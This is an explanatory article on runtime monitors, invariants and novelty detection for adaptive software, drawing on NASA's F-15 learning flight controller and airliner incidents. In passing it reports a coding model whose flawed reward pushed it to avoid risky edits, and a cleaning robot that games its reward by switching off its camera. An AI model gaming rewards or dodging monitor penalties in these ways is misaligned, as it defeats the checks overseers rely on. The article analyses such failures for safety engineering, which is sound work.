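# Novelty detection and training-data monitoring as runtime checks on adaptive software

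## What adaptive software is and why it is checked while it runs

Adaptive software changes its behaviour after release by learning from data it encounters in use. The part that updates itself in response to data is called the learner. Its training data are any data it updates on, whether engineers supplied them before release or the system gathered them afterwards. Examples of adaptive software include a flight controller that re-estimates how a damaged aircraft responds to its controls, and a programming assistant whose maker retrains it every few hours on what users did with its suggestions.

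Engineers usually build trust in a program before anyone depends on it, by testing it and sometimes by proving things about it. This is called verification and validation, or V&V. The evidence describes the program they examined, so if the program keeps learning afterward, the evidence becomes outdated and the checking has to continue. A runtime monitor does this checking. It is a separate program that observes the running system and raises an alarm when a stated condition fails. One kind, the novelty detector, scores how far a single input lies from nominal data, which engineers recorded in conditions they accept as normal. Other monitors inspect training data before the learner uses them, compare recent data with older data, or track the learner's internals.

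### Frozen, retrained in batches, or always learning

A frozen model keeps the parameters (internal numbers set during training) it had at release. It is not adaptive software, but it can still fail in conditions unlike those it learned from. Menzies and Pecheur (2004), in *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of ways to check AI systems, describe a decision tree that estimated how much effort software projects would take. The tree's estimates had a correlation of 0.82 with the true effort on its own training data, but below 0.25 on data from another project. Part of that gap arose because models usually score higher on examples they have already seen, and the rest because the tree suited the setting it was trained on but not the other.

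When a maker retrains a model in batches, the model changes in steps. The maker collects data from the model in use, trains a new version, tests it and swaps it in. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, updates its coding model Composer. Cursor turns users' responses into reward signals (scores that training tries to raise), adjusts the model's weights, and runs the result against its test suites. If the tests show no significant regression, it releases the new version, as often as every five hours. Daily Dose of Data Science dates this account to March 2026.

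Engineers cannot pause to test a model that updates with each new observation. Liu, Cukic and colleagues (2006), in *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, studied a flight-control network with two modes of learning. In one mode, the network trains immediately on the new data point from each cycle of the control loop. In the other, it trains from a buffer of stored points, which is somewhere between continuous learning and learning in very small batches. The boundary between the two kinds of adaptive software is therefore blurred, but the practical difference is large because batch learning gives engineers a finished model to examine.

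Similarly, ISO guidance on risk management for medical devices that use machine learning distinguishes retraining a model after a period of use from having it learn continuously from patient data.

### Why a certificate can go out of date

Menzies and Pecheur note that adaptive software can repair or improve itself, but that this ability might make obsolete any certification it earned before adapting. A certificate rests on evidence about one particular mapping from inputs to outputs, and the learner replaces that mapping with another. The new mapping depends on data that nobody has at the time of certification. Some learning algorithms also make random choices, so even a perfect forecast of the data would not determine what the software becomes. An update can leave intact every property the certifiers cared about, but the old evidence no longer shows that those properties hold.

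Testing can miss faults in complex software, even faults that have nothing to do with learning. NASA's Remote Agent, a program that ran the Deep Space One probe without help from the ground, went through a year of extensive tests and then froze when it first took control. Menzies and Pecheur trace the failure to an unlikely coincidence of timing between two parts of the program, which had never occurred in testing. Software that learns is even harder to test, because the situations to test also include every history of data it could have learned from.

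Certifying software again after every update is feasible when updates come in batches, and Cursor's routine is a light version of this, but a test suite catches only what it measures. Jackson and colleagues report that at one point Composer's training favoured asking clarifying questions over making risky edits, because the reward carried no penalty for code the model did not write. The rate of editing started to fall. The company says that it found the problem through monitoring and then changed the reward. Nobody outside the company has checked this account, though the company is reporting a problem with its own product. A controller that learns on every cycle cannot feasibly be retested after each update, so checking it depends much more on monitoring.

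Regulators recognize the problem but have not solved it. *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), lists data drift and out-of-distribution inputs (inputs unlike the training data) among the risks of AI devices. It describes traceable records of training data and model versions as especially important where a model adapts in use, but acknowledges that adaptive models may need considerations beyond those it covers.

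### The workshop of December 2000

Specialists had set out the main choices a quarter of a century earlier. From 5 to 7 December 2000 a workshop at Asilomar, California, brought together NASA engineers who were building autonomous and adaptive systems and researchers who worked on V&V. Pecheur, Visser and Simmons (2001), in *RIACS Workshop on the Verification and Validation of Autonomous and Adaptive Systems*, record what they concluded. Nine of the participants took up adaptive systems. They separated off-line systems, which engineers train and then verify, from on-line systems, which can change many times after deployment, and they agreed that the on-line kind is much harder to verify. For that kind they discussed three options:

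1. Verify continually, repeating the V&V as the system evolves.
2. Prove that learning cannot leave a safe region. Engineers first show by ordinary means that the system starts out safe, then prove that no update can make it unsafe.
3. Certify a whole class of learners. If a given structure of neural network is safe no matter what training data it receives, any network of that structure can adapt without further worry.

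A proof about the safe region or about the whole class would be more useful than any amount of monitoring, because it would establish safety before flight. Both kinds of proof need an exact definition of "safe" and a learner simple enough to reason about, and the group had neither. Engineers mostly use adaptive systems when they lack a good model of what they want to control, so they also lack a standard to verify against. The participants said they did not understand well what the requirements for an on-line system should be. Continual verification requires less than a proof but provides less assurance, because a monitor checks only behavior that actually occurs and cannot detect it in advance. The group thought monitoring must play an important part in safety but admitted that it was not clear what part. It also suggested restricting the learning itself, for instance by limiting how fast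 the network's weights may change.

Pecheur and colleagues warn that the problem may have no solution as stated. Statistical techniques might detect a dramatic change in the system's surroundings, but adaptation takes time, and the system might briefly be unstable or unsafe while the software adjusts to a hardware failure. They leave open whether that is acceptable. They suggest that a requirement could set a deadline, such as a return to a safe state within T seconds, or a minimum speed of adaptation. This concedes more than it appears to, because a functional invariant (a property of the system's behaviour that must hold whatever the learner has learned) would normally have to hold at every moment. With a deadline, a monitor needs a clock as well as a limit, and somebody has to decide how long the aircraft can survive in an unsafe state.

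Later research at West Virginia University, funded by NASA, favoured continual verification. Liu, Cukic and colleagues argue that nobody can list all environmental conditions in advance, and that abrupt changes in those conditions are likely to produce previously unseen learning behaviour. They conclude that continual monitoring is the most promising way to validate an adaptive system. In *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues propose using mathematical stability proofs to decide when the monitor needs to run, which would save computation in flight conditions already known to be safe.

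### A learning flight controller: NASA's F-15

Both West Virginia papers use as their case study the Intelligent Flight Control System, which NASA built for a heavily modified preproduction F-15B. The system was meant to get the best performance from a healthy aircraft and to stabilise a damaged one, including one with locked or failed control surfaces (Williams-Hayes, 2004, *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System*).

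The controller works from a set of 26 numbers, the stability and control derivatives. Each measures how strongly a force or turning moment on the aircraft responds to a change in one quantity, such as the angle at which the aircraft meets the air or the position of a tail surface. If the derivatives are wrong, the controller commands the wrong movements. Three components supply the derivatives, as Hageman, Smith and Stachowiak (2003) explain in *Integration of Online Parameter Identification and Neural Network for In-Flight Adaptive Control*.

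The baseline network learned the derivatives on the ground from wind-tunnel data. In flight it acts as a compact lookup table and does not learn. It is therefore a frozen model, as defined above, and still describes the undamaged aircraft even if the real one has been damaged.

Real-time parameter identification estimates derivatives by correlating the aircraft's responses with the movements of its control surfaces. It uses a moving window of data, ten seconds long in the published tests, and has no long-term memory. The estimates become erratic in smooth flight, when the aircraft moves too little, so confidence tests mark which ones are valid. The flight version estimated only 13 of the 26 derivatives, because several control surfaces tend to move together and their effects are hard to separate.

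The online network is the learner. It stores the discrepancy between the live estimate and the baseline, indexed by flight condition, and recalls it when the aircraft returns to that condition:

- discrepancy to learn = live estimate − average baseline value over the same window
- derivative sent to the controller = current baseline value + recalled discrepancy

On a healthy aircraft that the baseline describes well, the discrepancies stay near zero and the learner contributes little. After damage, the discrepancies grow and the learner's output starts to matter. A failed sensor can also produce a discrepancy, which is a problem because only the readings have changed, not the aircraft.

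Engineers had trained the baseline network on data for rectangular engine nozzles, but the aircraft flew with round ones. Nobody noticed the mismatch until after the 1999 flights, in which pilots complained of degraded handling in pitch. When the programme restarted in 2001, the team chose not to retrain the baseline, so that the error could serve as a built-in experiment. In flight, the live estimates moved one pitch derivative by more than 50 percent from its baseline value.

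During the summer 2003 flights that Williams-Hayes analyses, the system ran open loop. The aircraft recorded the learner's output and sent it to the ground, but the controller did not use it. Hageman and colleagues closed the loop in a piloted simulation, where the learning system improved flying qualities after a change in the aerodynamics. Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues also ran their monitoring experiments on a simulator.

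### Where the checks attach

Menzies and Pecheur place one filter before the learner and another after it. The first rejects data that look too anomalous to learn from. The second examines the learner's output, which has more structure than the raw input and so may reveal problems that the first filter could not detect. If the output looks wrong, a repair action keeps it from affecting the rest of the system.

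Liu, Cukic and colleagues add the middle position, inside the learner. They monitor the data going in, whether the network's internal structure is converging (which usually indicates successful learning), and the variability of the predictions coming out. They use several positions because no single aspect of an adaptive system is likely to be a reliable sign of correct operation. A check may also work for one design but not another. The stability monitor they built for learning on each cycle was not effective for learning from a buffer.

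The F-15's own software already had checks before and after the learner. The learner ignored any estimate that failed the confidence tests, and a safety monitor compared the derivatives with known limits before the controller received them. If an error was too large or lasted too long, the system switched to a lower mode. This mode served as a fallback, a simpler and separately checked function that takes over when the learner is not trusted. On an aircraft, the fallback may also be the pilot, and Menzies and Pecheur suggest this handover as one repair action.

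Unlike a filter on a frozen model, a filter in front of a learner has to keep out bad data without blocking the unfamiliar data the learner needs. Bad data can harm both the learner's immediate output and everything it does afterwards, which argues for strict filtering. But the F-15's learner exists to cope with damage, and data from a damaged aircraft are unfamiliar by definition. A filter that rejected everything unfamiliar would switch off the learning exactly when the pilot needed it. Liu, Cukic and colleagues therefore separate passing disturbances from lasting failures by how large the novelty is and how long it persists. Their filter blocks data from disturbances and admits data from failures. This delays learning, because the filter has to wait to see whether a disturbance passes.

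### Distributions, drift and the two ways to be wrong

A distribution is the pattern of how often different values, or combinations of values, turn up: over a month of flights, say, many readings near Mach 0.8 and few above Mach 1. Drift is a change over time in such a pattern, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. The two kinds call for different evidence:

- The inputs change while the right answer for each input stays the same. *Example:* a hospital begins to admit much older patients than those in the training data.
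- The right answer changes for the same input, which engineers often call concept drift. *Example:* after tail damage, the same angle to the airflow produces a different pitching moment.

Either kind of change can be gradual, as when a part wears, or sudden, as when it breaks. The Asilomar group judged that sudden, qualitative changes are generally harder for both the learner and V&V.

A novelty detector can miss drift because it checks one input at a time. Each of the older patients may be ordinary even though the mix of patients has changed. To detect that change, a monitor has to compare a collection of new inputs with reference data, a fixed or moving sample that represents earlier conditions. Concept drift can be even harder to detect, since the inputs may look the same and only the correct answers, which often arrive late or never, would show the change.

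Any of these monitors can make two kinds of error. It can raise a false alarm, as when a burst of sensor noise trips the detector on a healthy aircraft, or it can miss a real problem, as when a tail surface jams so close to its usual position that the readings still pass as normal. Loosening a monitor's threshold generally means fewer false alarms but more misses. In adaptive software, both errors also affect what the software learns. If an alarm blocks training data, a false alarm deprives the learner of good examples, while a miss lets it train on bad ones and carry the result into later flights.

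## Choosing the properties that must hold while the system learns

Engineers must state a condition before a runtime monitor can check it. For adaptive software, the conditions that matter most are functional invariants, which must hold whatever the learner has learned. On the F-15, the pitching moment produced by a given tail surface cannot be an invariant, because damage changes it and the learner is meant to adapt to that change. Suitable invariants include keeping every derivative within its known limits and never loading the wings beyond their design load. An invariant should be weak enough to hold through every legitimate adaptation but strong enough that a violation indicates a problem, and engineers rarely achieve both fully.

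### How much to require of a program that changes

Sheldon and Mili (2004), in *Characterizing Software Quality Assurance Methods*, rank the specifications that engineers might hold a program to, roughly from strong to weak:

- the exact function that the program computes as written
- the requirements that its programmers set out to satisfy
- a safety property, meaning a minimal condition that the program should satisfy even if it is otherwise incorrect
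- a test oracle, the rule by which testers judge an output right or wrong
- the same oracle, restricted to the data on which the program passed

The top of this list cannot be established for a learner, because static analysis (examining code without running it) cannot show what its function will become. The Asilomar group noted that full requirements are often missing too. At the bottom of the list, passing a test shows only that the program was right on the test data. To claim more, testers must assume that those data represent the whole range of inputs, which Sheldon and Mili call a doubtful proposition in most cases. The safety property is therefore the most useful level at which to write an invariant.

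Sheldon and Mili propose writing every verification result in one form:

P(S ⊒ R | A) = p

Given assumption A, system S satisfies specification R with probability p. Here "satisfies" means "refines", written S ⊒ R, so wherever R prescribes something, S delivers a result that R allows. A proof gives p = 1, at least in principle, and statistical testing gives a lower value. If two specifications hold independently, the probability that both hold is the product of their probabilities.

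Assuming that the invariants are independent matters little when each one's probability is high, even though one faulty update to a learner can break several at once. Ten independent invariants with p = 0.99 all hold with probability 0.904, and without independence the figure cannot fall below 0.90. Much more depends on A, which every result shares, and on S, the system as it was when somebody examined it. Sheldon and Mili left the application to adaptive programs for later work.

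### Properties that hold for any training data

Ideally, engineers could prove an invariant once, for every set of data the learner might meet. Mili worked towards proofs about learners with Cukic, Liu and others at about the same time. In *Towards the verification and validation of online learning systems*, Mili, Jiang and colleagues (2004) hold that traditional testing and proof cannot certify an online learner, because both rely on assumptions that do not hold for it. They offer a framework for reasoning about such systems, with preliminary results on concrete neural network models. According to the group's later paper, *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, its 2003 formal study of certain families of networks suggested that the learning data significantly affect what the system does. This is one of the reasons the group turned to monitoring.

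If behaviour depends that much on the data, a property that must hold for any data has to be enforced outside the learner, most easily in fixed code around it. *Verification and Validation of Neural Networks for Aerospace Applications* (2002), a guide that draws on experience with the F-15, describes a technique called clipping. Engineers set a valid range for each stability coefficient, and when the network's output exceeds the range, the software replaces it with the limit. The guide discusses clipping for the frozen baseline network, but it would also keep a learner's output within the limits, whatever the training data, because it does not depend on how the output was produced.

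This guarantee is narrow, because a clipped coefficient can still be badly wrong inside its range or jump from one end of the range to the other between two steps. The guide therefore also recommends checking smoothness by comparing the change in output with the change in input around a point, and doing so along the whole boundary of the network's domain as well as at the corners. Engineers do this once for a frozen network, but for one that keeps learning they would have to repeat the check after each update or add a second piece of fixed code that limits how far the output may move per step. A monitor also has to read the value before it is clipped, because the clipped value is always in range, even when the network's output is not.

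The same guide warns that a low mean squared error does not show that a network has learned adequately over its entire envelope. An average is therefore a poor invariant, because a controller can perform very well over a thousand steps and still make a lethal error in a single step.

### Assumptions plus system entail the requirement

Few useful properties hold unconditionally, so engineers need a way to keep track of the conditions. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, takes it from the assurance case, a document that sets out explicit claims about a system, the evidence for them, and the argument that connects the two. He proposes that parts of the argument should be theorems of this form:

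A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

If assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold, the design S provably meets requirement R. Once engineers write down an assumption, they can support it with further evidence, work out what would follow if it were false, and sometimes check it while the system runs.

Some proponents of assurance cases prefer the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument to formal logic. His model attaches qualifiers such as "presumably" to a claim and lists the circumstances that would rebut it. *Validation Framework for Assuring Adaptive and Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), from the University of Alabama in Huntsville, uses this model. Rushby objects that doubts in certification are about facts, unlike disagreements over ethics or taste, and that engineers can express them as extra assumptions. The second, practical point is stronger, at least for runtime checks, because a program can evaluate an assumption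 such as "at most one sensor has failed", provided the necessary data exist, but not a qualifier such as "presumably".

A learner raises a difficulty for the formula, because S is supposed to be the design that somebody analysed. One solution is to take the learner out of S and put a bound on its output among the assumptions:

- A₁: speed and altitude lie inside the envelope that the engineers tested.
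- A₂: at most one sensor is faulty.
- A₃: the gain that the learner supplies lies within 20 percent of nominal. (A gain is the number by which a controller multiplies an error to get a command.)
- S: the fixed control law that uses the gain.
- R: the aircraft's pitching motion settles after a disturbance.

The proof then covers only code that does not change, and the effect of learning enters through A₃, which a monitor can check at every step. Both A₃ and R are functional invariants here. A violation of A₃ comes earlier and may be harmless, but by the time R is violated the aircraft is already in trouble.

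Rushby makes a similar point about assumptions in general. A violated assumption does not necessarily mean that failure is near, because the system may not depend on that assumption in its current situation. Suitable responses range from logging the violation to starting a repair.

### What the monitors could have caught on two airliners

Rushby proposes that engineers monitor assumptions, anomalies and safety properties. He illustrates the differences among them with two incidents from 2005, both involving certified software that did not learn.

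On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, went through a series of wild excursions. The unit that supplies air and motion data to the autopilot had restarted while two of its accelerometers were faulty, but the restart algorithm assumed that at most one would be. As a result, the autopilot responded to essentially random inputs. The broken assumption was simple to state, but Rushby says that monitoring it directly would not have been feasible. A monitor would have had to identify which accelerometers were faulty, and if software could always do that, tolerating faults would be easy.

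Rushby's alternative for such cases is anomaly monitoring, which compares the running program with a record of its normal behavior, so nobody has to identify the broken assumption. A restart with two bad accelerometers would plausibly have looked unlike anything in the test record, although Rushby offers no experiment to show this. A safety monitor that checked, for instance, for a maximum pitch rate under autopilot could have caught the excursions, but only after they had begun and only if it took its readings from another unit. Rushby's suggested remedy, switching the autopilot to a different source of air data, also requires another unit.

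The other case involved an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London on 8 February 2005. Two of its engines stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty. The tanks feeding the other two were very low, though there was plenty of fuel elsewhere in the aircraft. The crew landed at Amsterdam. Two computers control the transfer of fuel between tanks, and the healthier one sends the commands. Both had known faults that day. The one judged healthier computed the right commands but could not put them on the data bus, so the pumps never received them. The backup systems stayed idle because the computers did not report that both had failed.

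A monitor that checked the computers against their own requirements would have detected no fault, because the requirements were wrong. Rushby argues more generally that developers of flight-critical software already test each unit very thoroughly against its specification, so a monitor at that level mostly repeats work they have done well and may miss larger problems. He would instead monitor properties of the whole system, such as the minimum fuel level in any tank that feeds an engine, because that check works whatever caused the tank to empty.

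This advice matters more for adaptive software. A learner can fully meet its own specification by reducing its error on every update, yet still be learning from a broken sensor and flying the aircraft badly.

### Why "eventually" needs a deadline

Put most directly, the failure on the A340 was that fuel should eventually have moved and did not. No monitor can detect a violation of that requirement, because after three hours without pumping, the pumps might still start in the fourth. Computer scientists call such a requirement a liveness property, meaning that something good must eventually happen. A safety property, in the technical sense, requires that something bad never happens. A violation of a safety property occurs at a definite moment, and everything needed to detect it has happened by then. Rushby cites analyses, including his own, showing that monitoring can ensure only safety properties.

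Adding a deadline removes the problem. "The fuel pumps should activate at least once per hour" is a safety property, because an hour without pumping violates it. The deadline still has to suit the system. An hour works only if a feeder tank holds more than an hour's fuel, with enough left over to give the crew time to act.

Mallozzi, Pelliccione and Menghi (2018), in *Keeping Intelligence under Control*, give two example requirements for driving: a car whose left turn signal is on must eventually turn left, or must turn left within 10 seconds. They point to a logic with three verdicts (satisfied, violated and inconclusive) for such cases. For one use of the signal, a monitor checking the first requirement can report "satisfied" once the car turns. Until then the verdict is inconclusive, and it can never become "violated". With the deadline, the monitor can report either "satisfied" or "violated"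 within 10 seconds.

However, the two versions mean different things. A car that waits 15 seconds for a gap in oncoming traffic violates the version with a deadline while behaving correctly. If software enforced that deadline by making the car turn, it would cause the accident that another invariant, the minimum distance to other vehicles, is meant to prevent. A deadline therefore adds a claim about how long is too long, and that claim needs its own evidence. Where two invariants can conflict, someone has to decide in advance which one takes priority.

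### Where invariants come from

Rushby recommends hazard analysis as the source of these properties. Analysts begin with an accident and work back through the events that could lead to it. On the A340, they might trace a stopped engine to an empty feeder tank, the empty tank to idle pumps, and the idle pumps to a computer that cannot reach the data bus. Each link suggests something to monitor. A check on the bus would give the crew hours of warning but cover only one cause, while a check on the tank would cover every cause but give much less warning.

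Aircraft makers already perform this kind of analysis at the level of the whole aircraft, so Rushby expects that modest changes to current practice would yield explicit safety claims that software can check. DO-178B, the standard that he says developers generally follow for flight software, is less helpful because it mainly concerns whether code matches its requirements. Hazard analysis covers only the hazards that analysts think of, which is a particular weakness for software meant to handle unforeseen situations.

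Physical relations between command and response are a second source of properties. If a tail surface moves by 2 degrees and the relevant derivative predicts a pitch acceleration of 4 degrees per second squared, a measured value of 1 means that something is wrong. On an adaptive aircraft, it is hard to decide which prediction to trust. A monitor that uses the frozen baseline will raise an alarm whenever the learner has real damage to correct. If the monitor uses the learner's latest estimate instead, the gap between predicted and measured response closes in the same way whether the learner is adapting to real damage or to a broken sensor.

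Some relations still hold after damage, which makes them better invariants. In wings-level flight, the rate at which the measured pitch angle changes must equal the pitch-rate gyroscope's reading, even if the aircraft has lost part of its tail. If the two differ, a sensor is probably at fault. If they match but the response to a command is still wrong, the aircraft itself has probably changed, and the learner should be allowed to adapt to the change.

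Limits on what is physically plausible need more caution than they seem to. On 12 May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, rolled at more than 40 degrees per second during a major upset. Its display system treated that rate as implausible and reset a data bus, which blanked the pilots' instruments while they were trying to recover. This software did not learn either. Its designers presumably based the limit on roll rates in ordinary airline service, but the check mattered most outside those conditions. An invariant that must hold whatever happens needs a limit based on what the aircraft can physically do.

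### Mining invariants from test runs

When nobody can state the right properties, a tool can generate candidates. Daikon, which is widely used, takes records of a program's variables over many runs and finds relations that held in all of them, such as "x is never negative" or "y is always larger than x". Rushby suggests using it to build the model of normal behaviour for anomaly monitoring. Security researchers often derive such a model from the program's code instead, which works when they expect a virus to change the program later. In adaptive software, the fault may already be in the code, so a model derived from the code would include the fault as normal behaviour. A model built from records of thorough testing should exclude the fault, because testers would have noticed and fixed it.

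*Adaptive Runtime Verification for Autonomic Communication Infrastructures* (Denaro, Mariani and colleagues) describes how this could work for networked software whose surroundings change unpredictably. During testing, the method records the data that components exchange and the order in which they call each other. Daikon infers relations between inputs and results from the data, and a separate algorithm condenses the call sequences into a small state machine. Once the software is in service, the communication infrastructure checks it against both the relations and the state machine. The method does not require the software being checked to learn.

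The weakness of the whole approach is that the tool can mistake gaps in the tests for invariants. In one of the paper's examples, everyone in the test runs lived in the United States and was no older than 15, so the tool concludes that age ≤ 15 and country = US. The first adult customer and the first Canadian then each break an invariant, even though nothing has gone wrong.

Some of these alarms would occur even if the tests matched service conditions exactly. Suppose a mined rule is that a value never exceeds the largest one seen in 999 test runs. A new run is as likely as any of those 999 to have the largest value, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking the rule. Over 10,000 runs in service with no failure or drift, one such rule would raise about 10 false alarms on average, and 50 such rules would raise about 500.

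So a violation needs a diagnosis before it leads to action. Denaro and colleagues treat a violation followed by an error message from the application as a reliable sign of a real fault, and they propose looking for groups of violations that occur together. Operators judge the remaining violations. If the new behaviour proves legitimate, the developers test it further and update the invariants. Rushby similarly advises logging an anomaly, without starting a repair, when an untested situation is the more likely explanation. The log then also serves as a list of cases to test. Denaro and colleagues say that operators can handle the violations in an adequately tested system after some preprocessing, but their position paper reports no detection or false-alarm rates to support this.

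The main concern with adaptive software is its updating. Invariants mined before release describe the learner as it was at that point, and a learner that works as intended will break them. If operators widen an invariant every time a break looks harmless, the invariant shifts along with the learner's behaviour, and behaviour that worsens gradually might never produce a break that looks serious. Mined invariants are more useful for checking the parts around the learner that should not change, or as prompts for investigation. Limits that must never move should come from hazard analysis or physics.

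### Using invariants to block or correct the learner

A monitor that looks only at past events can report damage only after it happens. The monitor in Kim and Ng (2004), *Stable adaptive control with online learning*, acts earlier by rejecting any controller suggested by the learning algorithm that would lead to instability. Kim and Ng use this monitor because it is difficult to prove in advance that a learning method will always yield stable controllers.

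Mallozzi and colleagues propose a monitor that checks each action chosen by a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The monitor predicts the action's effect using a model of the surroundings. If the action would break an invariant, the monitor blocks it and sends feedback that lowers the learner's reward. They acknowledge that prediction takes time. While a monitor works out whether a car can cross a junction within 2 seconds, the light may turn red, and a faster, cruder check may be inaccurate. They did not test the design in an experiment.

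The feedback also carries a risk that follows from a problem they describe. A learner can earn high reward in ways its designers never intended, as when a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess switches off its camera. If breaking an invariant reduces reward, training favours any behaviour that avoids the penalty, including dangerous behaviour that the invariant does not cover.

In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu et al. use a monitor to collect behaviour that breaks the required property, then retrain the control network on new data drawn from those cases. They report a higher rate of safe behaviour on two control tasks. This loop is slower and changes the network in separate rounds, so engineers could test each version before release.

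### How much time an invariant leaves

An invariant is useful only if the system can respond before a violation does harm. Suppose engineers approved the gain in assumption A₃ above within 20 percent of nominal, and the learner may change it by at most 0.5 percent of nominal per step, at 20 steps a second. Starting from nominal, the gain can reach the limit in 20 / 0.5 = 40 steps, or 2 seconds, and step 41 can violate the invariant. The system has to detect the problem, decide what to do and respond within those 2 seconds.

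In general:

time available = (limit − current offset) / (largest change per step × steps per second)

The denominator here is 10 percent of nominal per second. If the learner has already moved the gain to 12 percent above nominal, for good reasons, only 8 percent remains and the time shrinks to 0.8 seconds. The full two seconds are available when the aircraft is healthy, which is when they are least likely to be needed.

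The alarm threshold has to be below the 20 percent limit, because switching to the fallback takes time. Suppose the monitor reads the gain every 0.1 seconds and requires three readings in a row beyond the threshold, to rule out a glitch. The first reading may come 0.1 seconds after the crossing, and the other two take 0.2 seconds more. If switching to the fallback takes another 0.3 seconds, the total delay is 0.6 seconds, in which the gain can move by 6 percentage points. The threshold must therefore be 14 percent or lower. Each extra confirming reading lowers it by another percentage point, which narrows the range in which the learner can work undisturbed.

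This arithmetic depends on the limit of 0.5 percent per step, which is only an assumption until fixed code outside the learner enforces it. That code has to limit the gain itself. Limiting the network's weights, as the Asilomar group suggested, is not enough by itself, because a small change in weights can produce a large change in output.

Engineers could go further and clip the gain at 20 percent, which would make the invariant unbreakable. A monitor would still be useful, since a gain that stays at the limit for several seconds shows that the updates keep pushing it outward. The learner may be following a bad sensor, or the aircraft may have lost half its tail and need a gain 35 percent above nominal. In the second case, the approved range, which was worked out for an intact aircraft, would prevent the controller from doing its job. The monitor cannot distinguish the two cases from the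 gain alone, so it also needs to check the data that the learner receives.

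## Building a detector for unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can use a novelty detector to check the data that reach the learner. The detector treats any input that scores above a threshold as novel. A high score means that nobody has evidence about how the system behaves on inputs like that one. The input may still be correct, and the learner may still handle it well.

### Why the detector trains on nominal data alone

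A one-class method describes only the region that nominal data occupy and treats everything outside it as novel, including failures that nobody thought of. An ordinary classifier instead learns a boundary between labelled examples of nominal and faulty behaviour. Liu and colleagues decided against an ordinary classifier for the F-15 because nobody can anticipate every failure, and because most classifiers get worse in failure conditions, where the data are also poor. For example, a classifier trained on normal flight and jammed stabilators (the moving tail surfaces) could easily classify a torn aileron (a hinged surface on the wing that controls roll) as normal.

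Nominal data alone cannot show how many failures the detector will miss, so engineers still need recorded or simulated failures to test it. They should keep those failures out of the fitting, or the detector will be tuned to the ones they happened to have. *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers* (Tax and Duin, 2001) offers a partial substitute, which is to tune the boundary using artificial outliers. Evenly scattered outliers show how much empty space the boundary encloses. Real failures are not evenly scattered, so the share of artificial outliers the detector catches does not predict the share of real failures it will catch.

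### The smallest sphere around the data

*Data Domain Description using Support Vectors* (Tax and Duin, 1999) introduced the method the F-15 researchers used, now known as support vector data description (SVDD). SVDD finds the smallest sphere that contains the nominal data and rejects whatever falls outside it. The derivation takes four steps.

1. Call the centre a, the radius R and the nominal points x₁ to x_N. Minimise R² on condition that ‖xᵢ − a‖² ≤ R² for every point.
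2. Give each condition a multiplier αᵢ ≥ 0, which measures how hard that point presses against the sphere, and combine everything into one function: L = R² − Σ αᵢ(R² − ‖xᵢ − a‖²).
3. Set the slope of L to zero. For R this gives Σ αᵢ = 1. For a it gives a = Σ αᵢxᵢ, so the centre is a weighted average of the data.
4. Put both results back into L. What remains is to choose the multipliers that maximise Σ αᵢ(xᵢ·xᵢ) − Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ).

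Most multipliers are zero. The points with positive multipliers are the support points, which lie on the surface and alone determine the sphere. For example, if the nominal points are at 0 and 1 on a line, the centre is 0.5 and the squared radius is 0.25. A third nominal point at 0.3 would get a multiplier of zero and leave the centre and radius unchanged.

Step 3 has a gap that went unrepaired for years. The slope with respect to R is really 2R(1 − Σ αᵢ), which is also zero when R is zero, and in that case the multipliers need not sum to 1. Chang, Lee and Lin fix this in *A Revisit to Support Vector Data Description* by treating R² as the unknown instead of R and proving that the maximisation in step 4 has the same optimum as the original problem. The usual formulas still hold for all sensible settings.

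### Bending the boundary with a kernel

Nominal flight data rarely fill a sphere. They may form a curved band, or two separate clumps for cruise and landing, and a sphere around them would also take in a lot of space where no nominal point lies. Step 4 uses the data only through products of pairs, so Tax and Duin could replace each product with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two points are. The F-15 researchers chose the Gaussian kernel:

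K(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / s²)

The kernel equals 1 when two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on the width s. Using it in effect places the data in a space with many more dimensions and fits the sphere there. In the original space, the sphere appears as a flexible boundary that can follow a curve or split into separate regions.

The detector accepts a new input z when its squared distance from the centre is no more than R²:

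score(z) = 1 − 2 Σ αᵢK(z, xᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ R²

R² is the score of any support point on the surface. The last sum does not involve z, so the software can compute it once and store it, as Chang and colleagues point out.

Take the two nominal points 0 and 1 again, with s = 1. By symmetry each gets a multiplier of 0.5. The similarity between them is e⁻¹ = 0.368, so the stored sum is 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.368) = 0.684. The scores follow:

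- Nominal point 0: 1 − (1 + 0.368) + 0.684 = 0.316, which is R².
- Input 0.5: its similarity to each nominal point is 0.779, so it scores 1 − 1.558 + 0.684 = 0.126. The detector accepts it.
- Input 2: its similarities are 0.018 and 0.368, so it scores 1 − 0.386 + 0.684 = 1.298. The detector rejects it.

The boundary is tight, so an input of 1.05, barely past the edge, scores 0.354 and fails. Far from the data, the score levels off because every similarity drops to zero and only 1 + 0.684 remains. An input of 3 already scores 1.666, and inputs of 10 and 100 both score 1.684. This kind of score shows that an input lies outside the boundary but is a poor measure of how far outside. That matters to anyone who wants to use the degree of novelty to tell a passing disturbance from a lasting failure.

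### Choosing the width and the strictness

With s = 0.5 instead of 1, the same two points give a squared radius of 0.491, and the input 0.5 scores 0.773, so the detector now rejects a value halfway between two nominal ones. It rejects that value at widths below about 0.64 and accepts it above, and two data points are not enough to determine which is right. In *The Mean and Median Criterion for Automatic Kernel Bandwidth Selection*, Chaudhuri, Kakde and colleagues (2017) explain that, generally, a small width fits the training data too closely and reports too many anomalies, while a large one misses many. They propose a way to compute the width from the nominal data alone, and report that it is quick and competitive with earlier methods.

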